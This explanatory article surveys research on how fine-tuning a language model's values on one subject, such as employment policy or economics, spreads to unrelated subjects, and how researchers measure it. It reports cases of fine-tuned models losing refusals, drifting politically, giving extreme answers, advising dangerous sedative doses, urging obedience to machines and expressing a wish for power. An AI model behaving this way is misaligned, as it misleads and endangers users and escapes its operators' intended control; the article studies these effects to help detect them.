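# Unintended effects of fine-tuning a language model's values in one domain

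## What it means to change a model's values locally

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies, public bodies and governments use it to adapt large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some want to change the values expressed in a model's answers, as well as its vocabulary or knowledge of local law. But training on one subject often changes a model's answers on others, including subjects absent from the training examples.

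Governments want local versions of existing models because few countries can build a leading model of their own. According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), governments around the world want systems that respect local laws and reflect local norms and values, and the company is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported on a fine-tuned ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. One person who had worked on that project said the country hoped the chatbot would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's. For its own consumer products, OpenAI promises that localization may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI can keep that promise only if it can change one part of a model's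 behavior without changing the rest.

### How a model gets its dispositions

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The network is in effect a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they have the network predict each next token in a huge collection of text and adjust the weights a little each time to reduce the error.

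A pretrained language model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

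Post-training turns a language model into one that answers questions, and Lambert divides it into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference training, it learns to favor the answers people prefer. The newest kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is used for problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems.

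All this takes little computation compared with pretraining. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, took 4.9 units of computation for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning from human preferences, against 3,640 for pretraining the underlying model. Less than 2 percent of the computation went into making the model follow instructions the way people preferred. The preferences came from about 40 people, most of them English speakers, and InstructGPT's developers acknowledged that this group did not represent everyone their models would affect.

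Pretraining text has leanings because some groups write far more of the web than others. But in *Scopes of Alignment*, Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) consider post-training at least as responsible for current models' tilt toward dominant cultures. An operator's fine-tuning is further post-training, done later by someone else.

### What an operator can change

The operator gets a starting model, already post-trained, and can alter its behavior with or without touching the weights.

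The least invasive tool is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Few-shot prompting adds example answers to the model's input, typically 10 to 100 in the early experiments that Türkoğlu describes. Neither method changes the weights, so an operator can get the starting model back by deleting the text.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The operator writes questions with ideal answers, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers, given the question and the preceding tokens. Nothing in this procedure restricts the change to the subject of the examples. Even if all the examples are about pay, the weights that training adjusts also produce the model's answers about medicine and history.

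Preference training needs two answers to each question, one preferred and one rejected. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares each answer's probability under the model being trained with its probability under a frozen copy. It then trains the model to increase this ratio for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide for customers, recommends a round of supervised fine-tuning first. The guide also describes a setting called beta, which ranges from 0 to 2. Higher values keep the model closer to its previous behavior. The same value applies to the whole training job, so an operator cannot set it high for questions about medicine and low for questions about pay.

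Either kind of training can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might add to it the product of two smaller matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which together hold about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. Training therefore takes fewer computing resources, but the change can still affect answers on any subject, because the added matrices take part in computing every answer unless the operator switches them off.

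According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retiring products, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and will close it to new training jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. After that, an operator will have to negotiate with OpenAI, find another vendor, or train a model whose weights are public.

### Values, and the argument for setting them locally

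*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) points out that research on aligning AI with human values seldom defines "values". Varshney and colleagues define them as "fundamental beliefs that guide behaviors", but experiments on language models can measure only the behavior. For testing purposes, a model's values are its tendencies in the judgments it makes, the advice it gives and the requests it refuses. These tendencies are frequencies, since a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. If a model advises employers to publish salary ranges in 80 answers out of 100 before training and 95 out of 100 afterwards, its values have changed in this sense, whether or not it has any inner experience.

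One way to decide who should set these tendencies is the principle of subsidiarity, which holds that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them well. Da Silva's *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers* examines a version that gives authority by default to the body that represents the people most affected and can deal with the problem. European Union law contains a similar rule, which EUR-Lex's *Principle of subsidiarity* summarizes as taking decisions as close to the citizen as possible.

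Applied to AI, subsidiarity favors local fine-tuning. Unlike a developer abroad, a national employment service knows its country's labor law and answers to its public. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that the organizations deploying a model need tools to enforce local norms on top of a shared norm. Da Silva, however, doubts that subsidiarity can settle many questions without other principles.

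The argument depends on a technical premise called the containment assumption: fine-tuning changes the model's answers within the target domain, meaning the questions on which the operator intends a change, and leaves its other answers as they were. Any change outside the target domain, even a welcome one, is spillover. An employment service has the standing to decide how its assistant talks about pay, but not how it talks about vaccines or prison sentences. If training on pay also changes those answers, the service has made decisions that belong to someone else, very likely without noticing.

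### An employment service and its 200 answers

Suppose a public employment service runs a chat assistant for job seekers and small employers. The starting model tends to recommend individual salary negotiation and hiring for "fit". National policy favors published pay scales and interviewing the long-term unemployed first. Staff write 200 polite, lawful and accurate questions and answers about hiring and pay that follow the policy, and the service fine-tunes the model on them. The assistant now follows the policy when it answers new questions about hiring and pay.

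The case is invented, but a real experiment closely resembles it. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 50 workplace answers about hiring, performance reviews, conflict resolution and policy, written in the polished style of a human-resources consultant. The model's answers on unrelated political subjects also shifted.

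Three sorts of spillover could trouble the employment service.

*Safety erosion* is a loss of refusals. For example, a job seeker asks the assistant to forge a reference from a former employer. The starting model declined such requests, but the fine-tuned model writes the letter, even though none of the 200 answers had anything to do with forgery. The usual explanation, according to Graham and colleagues' summary of earlier work, is that new training makes the model forget some of its safety training.

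*Ideological generalization* is a shift in the model's stance on subjects unrelated to the training. For example, when users ask about prison sentences or carbon taxes, the assistant's answers have drifted toward the positions that usually go together with the service's labor policy in political debate. Each answer may be defensible on its own, so the drift is visible only when someone compares many answers and sees that they have moved in the same direction.

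*Emergent misalignment* is a kind of spillover that usually follows training on harmful material, so the example has to change to illustrate it. Suppose a careless contractor supplied the 200 answers, and they explain to employers how to cheat workers out of overtime without getting caught. Afterwards, a user asks how to unwind after a long shift, and the assistant suggests a dangerous dose of sedatives. Another user asks about the future of work, and the assistant says people should take orders from machines. Neither user asked for anything harmful, whereas in the forged reference example the user had the bad intention and the model only stopped refusing to help.

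An operator has to test for each of these separately, because a test for one can miss the others. A set of forbidden requests would expose the forged reference but not the drift on prison sentences, which a political questionnaire would catch while missing the sedatives. The categories can also overlap in a single model. A model that has drifted politically may defend political violence, which researchers could reasonably classify as ideology or as misalignment.

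### How researchers detect spillover

The basic test is to put the same prompts to the starting model and the fine-tuned model and compare the answers. Because answers vary from run to run, researchers collect several for each prompt and score them. Graham and colleagues define the shift on a prompt as a simple difference:

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before fine-tuning

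One could score the employment assistant's answers on criminal sentencing from 0 (harsh) to 1 (lenient). If the starting model averages 0.50 and the fine-tuned model 0.62, the shift is +0.12.

Testers can check whether the training worked by asking new questions about hiring and pay. To find spillover, they have to ask about subjects outside the target domain, first neighboring ones such as pensions and strikes, then distant ones such as sentencing or holiday plans. Questions with no political content are also useful. Graham and colleagues asked their models, among other things, whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. A large shift in those answers would suggest that fine-tuning had disturbed the model generally, and would weaken the case that a stance had spread.

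A before-and-after difference still does not show which feature of the training data caused it. Fine-tuning on any 200 answers about employment might change a model's tone or its politics. Researchers therefore train a matched control, a second model fine-tuned in the same way on comparable data that lacks the feature under study. For the employment service, the control would be trained on the same 200 questions with neutral answers of similar length and style. If the control averages 0.55 on sentencing, 0.05 of the shift comes from training on employment questions and the remaining 0.07 from the policy stance. The control helps explain what caused the shift, but the service's users are still exposed to the full 0.12. Graham and colleagues used a similar design for their main comparison, with 200 economics questions that each had a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer.

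Graham and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with few-shot prompting. They put five randomly drawn training examples in the starting model's system prompt, repeated this with five different draws, and asked the same test questions. Any shift from prompting comes from associations the starting model already had, and the extra shift in the fine-tuned model comes from the change in weights. An operator could run this check before paying for training.

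Scoring thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most experimenters use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. In the economics experiments, GPT-4.1 graded each answer on a scale from 0 to 100, with a description of each endpoint. A judge may have political leanings too, and GPT-4.1 was also the starting model, so Graham and colleagues graded the answers again with three other models. They also ran a version with no judge, in which the model being tested had to pick option A or B and a program counted the letters.

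No scoring method can detect a shift on a subject the test leaves out. Graham and colleagues chose their test subjects by hand and acknowledge that they cannot detect shifts on dimensions they did not anticipate. A clean result for the employment service would rule out spillover only on the subjects its testers thought of. Vendors' checks are narrower. OpenAI tests fine-tuned models in 13 safety categories, such as violence, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks a model that fails too often in any of them. These tests may well catch a decline in safety, but they would miss a drift on sentencing unless it amounted to what OpenAI counts as propaganda. In its guide, OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations.

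Four kinds of evidence help test the containment assumption, which is that a change to a model's values on one subject stays within that subject. Controlled training experiments are the best guide to cause and effect, though their datasets are often small and artificial. Developers' accounts of their own training cover models that people use, but usually lack a matched control. Measurements of models' internal workings help explain why a change spreads from one subject to another. Researchers have also tested methods for confining a change to its subject and measured how much it still spreads.

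## Experiments that train a political stance on one subject

Training a model on partisan answers about one political topic and then asking it about others tests whether the effects of fine-tuning stay contained. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran this test directly for the first time. They took opinion-survey questions from Pew Research and had GPT-4 write similar ones, for a total of about 6,000 on six topics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 then wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, each in under 100 words and without naming the leaning. For example, the right-leaning answer on affirmative action mentions merit and qualifications but no party.

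These topics overlap. A question about whether immigrants lower wages, for example, concerns both immigration and the economy, so training on it would teach a model about both. Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 flag every training question that touched one of the other five topics, and they removed those questions. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 question-and-answer pairs at a time, all from one side of one topic, and then tested each resulting model on all six topics.

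### The bias score

GPT-4 labeled every test answer as left, neutral or right, and the labels give a bias score:

bias score = share of right-leaning answers − share of left-leaning answers

The score runs from −1, when every answer leans left, to +1, when every answer leans right. Suppose a starting model's answers on science are 50 percent left-leaning, 40 percent neutral and 10 percent right-leaning. Its score is 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40. If the shares after fine-tuning on immigration are 20, 45 and 35 percent, the score is 0.35 − 0.20 = +0.15, a shift of +0.55.

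A model can score near zero by giving mostly neutral answers or by leaning left and right about equally often. Llama-2-7B started at about zero on immigration, which Chen and colleagues describe as a relatively neutral position, but only 2 percent of its answers were neutral. The rest split almost evenly between left and right.

GPT-3.5 changed more than Llama-2-7B. After training on right-leaning answers about race, its score on science went from −0.52 to +0.35 and its score on guns from −0.11 to +0.83. After right-leaning training on any one topic, it gave more right-leaning than left-leaning answers on the others. Llama-2-7B was less consistent. Training it on right-leaning answers about guns did not change its score on immigration, and training it on right-leaning answers about immigration moved its score on guns to the left, from −0.06 to −0.25.

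These scores probably overstate how partisan the models would sound in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues tested the models by asking for a response reflecting "a distinct political ideology", which discourages hedging and which few users would request. But the starting models got the same prompt, so the change in scores after training must come from the training.

GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and graded the test answers, so a fine-tuned model might only have learned to use phrases that GPT-4 recognizes as partisan. To check, Chen and colleagues gave the models the Political Compass test, which consists of 62 propositions written by people, and scored it with the test's own algorithm. Left-leaning training moved both models toward the libertarian left and right-leaning training moved them toward the authoritarian right, whichever topic they had trained on. When Claude 3 Sonnet graded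 written answers to the same propositions, right-leaning training shifted GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89 but Llama-2-7B by only 0.03 to 0.34.

### Small and diluted datasets

An operator will often have far fewer than 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues tested smaller sets, but only on Llama-2-7B and only with answers about gender and sexuality. One hundred left-leaning pairs moved the model's scores on the economy and race close to −1, and its score on immigration to about −0.7. One hundred right-leaning pairs moved it clearly to the right on the economy and race, but hardly at all on immigration.

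They also mixed 1,000 partisan pairs into the 52,000 general-purpose examples of Alpaca, a public training set, so that about 2 percent of the data was partisan. The model still shifted substantially on topics outside gender and sexuality. Alpaca alone moved it somewhat to the left, so the right comparison is with the Alpaca-only model. The test varied the proportion of partisan data but kept the number of partisan examples at 1,000, which is five times as many as in the employment service's whole dataset.

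Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, used the same dataset to train four open models newer than GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Training on one topic again shifted the models' stances on other topics, which the researchers attribute to neurons that handle political stance in general.

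*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports that training models on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their answers less as questions moved further in meaning from the training material. The shift still appeared in a practical task that measures gender bias. Documents that presented claims about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis as facts had a narrower effect. They changed the models' sentiment on closely related questions, but not on tangential questions or practical tasks. An operator might therefore get less spillover by training on facts about local policy than on advice that supports the policy, although nobody has yet compared the two on the same policy.

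### Training data that would pass a review

Graham and colleagues asked whether a political stance also spreads from training data that looks like ordinary professional writing. Their experiment on workplace advice resembles the employment service's project more closely than training on opinions about guns does.

For their main test, on the 200 economics questions, Graham and colleagues had Claude write the right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to each question together, so that they would differ in little besides stance. The instructions banned mention of political parties, politicians and culture-war topics, as well as moralizing. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer recommends narrow taxes at low rates and the left-leaning answer recommends taxing capital gains and wealth transfers, both in the style of a textbook. Every dataset passed OpenAI's moderation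 check, and a human reviewer would have trouble calling any of the answers false.

Graham and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set. They scored political lean from 0 (right) to 1 (left), the reverse of Chen and colleagues' scale, so a negative shift is a move to the right.

The first measure, breadth, is the range of subjects absent from the training data on which the average shift differs reliably from zero. The tests covered ten political and social categories, such as criminal justice, health and cultural taste, and eight everyday ones, such as food and leisure. The model trained on right-leaning economics shifted by −0.186 on average, and the model trained on left-leaning economics by +0.168. A separate calculation over only the ten political and social categories gives a shift of about 0.20 in each direction. The starting model averages about 0.58 on those categories, so it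 ends up near 0.38 after right-leaning training and near 0.78 after left-leaning training.

Both models shifted in all ten categories. Training on right-leaning economics had its largest effect on criminal justice (−0.32), and it moved even consumer preferences by −0.18. Answers to questions about hobbies and practical skills, which served as a check for general disturbance, moved by −0.02 after right-leaning training and +0.05 after left-leaning training. Some of the spread looks like word association. Models trained on right-leaning economics chose starboard over port more often than before, though they did not come to prefer east over west.

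Training on practical business advice had nearly as strong an effect as training on academic economics. The dataset had only 62 questions, on matters such as pricing and revenue forecasts. Its right-leaning version shifted GPT-4.1 by −0.135 and its left-leaning version by +0.131, or 73 and 78 percent of the corresponding shifts from academic economics. The balanced version shifted it by about −0.01, so the stance accounts for nearly all of the change.

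The 50 workplace answers shifted the model by +0.152, 90 percent as much as left-leaning economics did. This result is the closest to the employment service's case, but it is harder to interpret because Graham and colleagues made no balanced version of the workplace answers, and because these answers are more political than the business advice. One treats a return-to-office rule as a question of fairness to caregivers and disabled employees, and another discusses pronouns, so some of the test questions on social values are fairly close to the training data.

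Claude wrote all of that training text, so human writing might not have the same effect. To test this, Graham and colleagues trained on published questions and answers from American think tanks, word for word, with 147 from the right and 92 from the left. The shifts were −0.07 and +0.11, respectively. These texts are openly political and cover a mix of subjects, so they are little help in judging how far the effects of a narrow dataset spread, but they do show that human-written data can cause the effect too.

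An operator who checks only that the model still works would miss these effects. The starting model scored 94.6 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, and every fine-tuned model scored within a percentage point of that except one trained on false statements about food.

### Extreme answers

Graham and colleagues also wrote 85 prompts meant to draw out hard-right views and 85 meant to draw out hard-left views, and had a judge score the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. Training on right-leaning economics raised the model's score on the hard-right set from 0.09 to 0.28, and training on left-leaning economics raised its score on the hard-left set from 0.11 to 0.37. Among the worst answers, a model trained on right-leaning economics in a chat tone attributed most of a racial gap in IQ scores to genes, and the left-leaning economics model wrote that redistributing power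 usually takes violence or the threat of it.

Ideology explains only part of this increase. The model trained on right-leaning economics also rose to 0.31 on the hard-left set, and the balanced economics model matched its score of 0.28 on the hard-right set. But in a rerun of the hard-right set with more answers per prompt, the right-leaning model scored 0.40 and the balanced one 0.29, against 0.14 for the starting model. Training on balanced data therefore also produced about half of the increase. The likely reason is that training on dry academic answers makes the model discuss loaded questions it would previously have objected to, which is closer to safety erosion than to a change of politics.

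### Few-shot prompting compared with fine-tuning

For operators, the most useful result concerns a cheaper way to get the same behavior: few-shot prompting with five of the training examples. The second measure that Graham and colleagues use, amplification, is what fine-tuning adds:

amplification = shift from fine-tuning − shift from few-shot prompting

| Training data and test questions | Fine-tuning | Few-shot prompting |
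|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics, new economics questions | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Right-leaning economics, ten other categories | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| Left-leaning economics, new economics questions | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Left-leaning economics, ten other categories | +0.20 | +0.15 |

Putting five examples in the prompt changed the model's answers to new economics questions 70 to 80 percent as much as fine-tuning on 200 examples did. Outside economics, right-leaning examples in the prompt had almost no effect, while fine-tuning on right-leaning answers shifted the model by 0.20. An operator who wanted a right-leaning stance on economics could have gotten most of it from a prompt, with very little effect on other subjects.

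The left-leaning examples, by contrast, reproduced about three quarters of the spillover as well, so the effects of prompting were hardly more confined to the subject than those of training. GPT-4.1 already leans left, and a few left-leaning examples may be enough to bring that out across subjects. The right-leaning case therefore doesn't show that the effects of prompts generally stay on their subject.

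The prompt's design makes the right-leaning result stronger. Graham and colleagues used the prompt to tell the model to keep the same perspective and values "across all topics", so that prompting would have the best chance of matching fine-tuning. An operator's own prompt would not include this instruction, so its effects would probably spread less to other topics.

Prompting did not always work inside the target domain either. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers with a snobbish preference for classical music, which shifted it by −0.18 on new music questions. Putting five of those answers in a prompt produced no shift. They also tested food-safety answers in the style of a wellness magazine, which produced a shift toward credulous answers of 0.48 with fine-tuning but only 0.10 with prompting.

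Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a way to predict the effects of fine-tuning with few resources. It worked well for left-leaning economics, where the prompted model moved left in every category. For right-leaning economics, it missed the most important shift. Fine-tuning moved answers on criminal justice to the right by about 0.3, but prompting moved them to the left by 0.07. The prompted model moved clearly to the right only on the environment. With the classical-music answers, prompting moved several political categories to the left, while fine-tuning produced a weak average shift to the right.

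They also tried the preview on other researchers' data. With examples in which a model claims to be conscious, prompting produced the tested attitudes in 27 percent of answers on average, and fine-tuning in 32 percent. The results for individual attitudes differed much more. The prompted model expressed a wish for more power in 87 percent of answers and the fine-tuned one in 51 percent. With examples of insecure computer code, prompting did not reproduce the broad misbehavior that fine-tuning on them causes. If the employment service tries its examples in a prompt and answers on prison sentences change, it should expect fine-tuning to change them more, but if nothing changes, it has learned very little about what fine-tuning will do.

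### Balanced data, a second model and other tests

The balanced economics answers were meant as a matched control, but training on them also changed the model's answers. The table compares them with the partisan versions on four measures. In the forced-choice test, the model had to pick between a right-leaning and a left-leaning option. OpinionsQA is an outside test built from 1,506 Pew survey questions, and the gap measures how much closer a model's answers are to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

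| Training data | Written answers, GPT-4.1 | Left-leaning choices, GPT-4.1 | OpinionsQA gap, GPT-4.1 | Written answers, Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | n/a | 70% | +0.05 | n/a |
| Right-leaning economics | −0.20 | 42% | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Balanced economics | −0.05 | 59% | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.20 | 86% | +0.07 | +0.09 |

Graham and colleagues suggest that balanced economics carries right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual views. Alternatively, training on even-handed answers may simply have made the model more even-handed, since it started at 0.58 on a scale where 0.50 is neutral. In either case, the control's shift must be subtracted to isolate the effect of the stance. The stance accounts for about −0.15 of the right-leaning model's −0.20 shift. It accounts for about +0.25 in the left-leaning model, where it also had to offset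 the rightward shift from the balanced material. Operators can therefore expect some change in a model's political leaning even when their training examples are neutral.

The control matters more on Gemma-3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Graham and colleagues call the results there smaller but consistent in direction, which is fair for the left-leaning data. However, training on balanced answers moved Gemma-3 further to the right than training on right-leaning answers did, so this measure gives no evidence that the right-leaning stance spread. The forced-choice test does give some evidence, because the share of left-leaning choices fell from 39 percent to 21 percent after right-leaning training, but only to 32 percent after balanced training. Doubling the size of the added LoRA matrices, with the same number of passes through the data, increased the rightward shift from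 −0.02 to −0.04 and the leftward shift from +0.06 to +0.09.

The shifts on OpinionsQA look small, but the initial gap was also small, and right-leaning training removed most of it. The shifts were also concentrated in a few subjects, so it is too strong to say that the stance spread to "all other topics". On a 2020 survey about guns, the left-leaning model's gap was +0.21 and the right-leaning model's was −0.03, but the two models barely differed on trust in science and on automation.

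The meaning of left and right varies between countries, and both groups of researchers defined them in American terms. Graham and colleagues ran one non-American test, using the Wahl-O-Mat, a German public agency's tool that matches voters to parties. The starting model agreed most with the Greens. After left-leaning economics training, it agreed most with Die Linke, which is further left. After right-leaning training, it still agreed most with the Greens, but its agreement with the FDP, a pro-market party, rose from 49 to 63 percent. Training on answers to American-style economics questions therefore somewhat shifted the model's positions in German party politics.

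Training on economics answers that Claude had rewritten in the friendly style of a chat assistant, with the same arguments, reduced the shifts in written answers to −0.13 and +0.16. In the forced-choice test, however, the right-leaning model trained on the chat tone picked left-leaning options only 33 percent of the time, less often than the one trained on academic prose. An operator reading a sample of its written answers would therefore underestimate the change.

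The choice of judge made little difference to the direction of the shift. Results from the three other judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, closely matched GPT-4.1's on which categories had moved, though their estimates of the average right-leaning shift ranged from −0.14 to −0.21. Each reported model comes from a single training run, which is a larger source of uncertainty. The published error margins reflect variation between test questions, so they do not show how much a second run on the same data would differ. The average shift also depends partly on the test categories, which the researchers picked by hand.

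Graham and colleagues also tested one remedy, mixing the 200 economics answers with 200 ordinary questions about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. For right-leaning economics, the average spillover fell from −0.20 to −0.02, with a clear shift left only on the environment and on science. For left-leaning economics, it fell by half, to +0.10, and all ten categories still moved. They attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing left lean, which works against right-leaning training and reinforces left-leaning training. If they are right, an operator would need to measure the starting model's political lean to know how much mixing in ordinary questions will help.

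### From food safety to false health beliefs

Stances that are neither left nor right can also spread. Graham and colleagues wrote three sets of answers to 100 questions about food safety: one scientific, one pseudoscientific, and one accurate but written like a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. A judge rated the models' later answers from 0 (rigorous) to 1 (credulous).

The pseudoscience model became credulous about nearly everything, with a shift of +0.88 on health and +0.91 on science, and it lost 16 points on the math test. This is not very surprising, since its training data was false. The results for the model trained on accurate wellness-style answers are more troubling. It shifted by +0.48 on health and +0.41 on pet care, and its math score stayed about the same.

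Part of that shift is style. The judge was told to rate how an answer treats evidence, whether or not the answer is correct, and the wellness-style model's score also shifted by +0.27 on the hobby questions, where scores had barely changed in the economics tests. A separate test gives better evidence of harm. In 40 prompts, users described delusions or dangerous plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and a judge rated how firmly the model pushed back. The starting model scored 0.74, the wellness-style model 0.58 and the pseudoscience model 0.10.

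A model trained on marketing copy for food supplements, with research behind every claim, scored 0.59. Training on the right-leaning business advice lowered the score further, to 0.51, although the advice had nothing to do with health. The left-leaning version of the same advice left it at 0.73, and right-leaning academic economics raised it to 0.82. No simple account of ideology predicts this pattern, and a company fine-tuning a model on finance questions would probably not think to test for it.

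### Sports teams and musical taste

A preference can suggest a political identity even if it isn't about politics. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) tested whether training a model on sports preferences changes its political beliefs. Terry trained one version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to name teams from coastal American states as its favorites and another to name teams from the South, with just under 100 one-line examples each. He expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern model more conservative.

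Neither direction appeared. In nine questions, Terry asked each model to rate its support for issues such as abortion, gun rights and immigration from 0 to 9, and recorded the probability of each digit. The starting model put more than 95 percent of its probability on a single digit for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models spread theirs over several digits, sometimes centered a few points away from the original answer, and they resembled each other more than they resembled the starting model. Both supported gun rights and abortion more than before.

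Terry then asked the models to explain their more extreme ratings. Some explanations defended the rating and others contradicted it. One southern model rated its support for gay marriage 1 out of 9, then called marriage equality a basic human right. One of the coastal model's explanations read in full, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". He thinks the wider spread of ratings may be mostly incoherence, or may have appeared because the models learned to express opinions at all, since the starting model usually denies having any. The format of the data may also have contributed, because every example asked the same question and gave a different team, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over many answers.

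Training on musical taste did shift the model in the expected directions. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers about music, which favored country in one version and hip-hop, indie and pop in the other. The country version moved right by about 0.22 on average over the ten political and social categories, slightly more than the version trained on right-leaning economics, and the other version moved left by about 0.15. However, the music answers give a model more information than the name of a baseball team does. The country fan, for example, recommends "real songs with real instruments" for children and complains about filthy lyrics.

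Yet training on short answers can be enough to give a model a political stance. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, trained GPT-4.1 to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, and it began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Dishes from one country are more clearly associated with that country than a mixed list of coastal teams is with liberalism, which may be why Terry's models changed without taking a side. The sports result is still a spillover, and an operator could find it hard to detect, because an average over many political questions could be close to zero even if the answers to individual questions had become erratic.

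## Experiments that train a single value or character trait

A political stance combines opinions that people often hold together, which may be why training a model on some of them changes the others. An operator may also want to train a more basic value, such as fairness or respect for tradition, or a character trait such as warmth. Psychologists have a theory of which basic values go together in people, and researchers have used it to study spillover in language models.

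### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten basic values that people in all cultures recognize, each with its own goal. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, list them in four groups:

| Group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independence |
| | Stimulation | Excitement and challenge |
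| | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success |
| | Power | Social status and control |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and a stable society |
| | Conformity | Restraint of acts that harm others or break norms |
| | Tradition | Keeping cultural and religious customs |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself |
| | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and nature |

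Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, in the order of the table, so that the last value, universalism, is next to the first, self-direction. Neighboring values have compatible goals, and values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. For example, someone who cares a great deal about power tends to care less about universalism.

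Published pay scales and early interviews for the long-term unemployed are mostly matters of equality and social justice, which belong to universalism in Schwartz's circle of values. If a model's values have the same structure as people's, training the employment service's assistant on the 200 answers should also strengthen benevolence, which is next to universalism on the circle, and weaken power and achievement, which include wealth and ambition. The assistant might then give less encouragement to a user who asks whether to aim for a highly paid management job, though none of the training answers dealt with that question.

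Language models learn from text by people whose values conflict in these ways, so they could share some of this structure, though they need not.

### Related values in ordinary preference data

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models on fifteen values, one at a time, and looked for changes in the others. They chose values that show in conversation, such as empathy, honesty, curiosity, deception and violence, instead of using Schwartz's list. They used eight open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo families. Three had only been pretrained, and five were already post-trained.

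Arora and colleagues drew their training data from four public preference datasets. A language model listed the values expressed in each answer. To train honesty, for example, they kept only the pairs in which one answer expressed honesty and the other did not. They marked the answer that expressed honesty as preferred, even where the original raters had chosen the other. The resulting sets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy. They then used DPO to train one LoRA version of each model on each set.

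The labels were imperfect, since human annotators found the intended value in about 77 percent of sampled answers on average, and in only 38 percent of those meant to show empathy. Arora and colleagues think people expect empathy from any assistant and notice it only when an answer is unusually empathetic.

The fine-tuned models then responded to 6,360 writing requests on 212 political issues, with a system prompt that also told them to express the trained value. Models also expressed values related to the one they were trained on. Those trained on creativity often expressed innovation, those trained on honesty expressed respect and transparency, and those trained on justice expressed fairness. When post-trained models were fine-tuned on deception, however, the values they expressed most were transparency and accountability.

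This is weak evidence that training one value changes a different one. Justice and fairness are near-synonyms, and the model that labeled the answers could have given both labels to the same sentence. Answers that express justice probably express fairness too, so the model probably learned both directly from the training data. A test of Schwartz's prediction needs values that people regard as distinct, including some on opposite sides of the circle.

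### The Value Alignment Tax

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, built such a test on Schwartz's ten values. They use "tax" to mean the unintended shifts in other values, welcome or not, that accompany a change in the target value.

They had a language model write 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries, such as a free health fair in a crowded community center. Schwartz's ten values divide into 56 narrower ones, and for each of these the model wrote one action that expresses the value in the scene and one that suppresses it, or 29,568 actions in all. The model under test rates actions on a five-point scale, which Chen and Shen convert to scores from −1 to +1, reversing the sign for actions that violate the value. Averaging these scores gives the model's overall score for a value. Two measures follow from the scores before and after an intervention:

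gain = target value's score after − target value's score before

gain-normalized deviation of another value = average change in that value ÷ size of the gain

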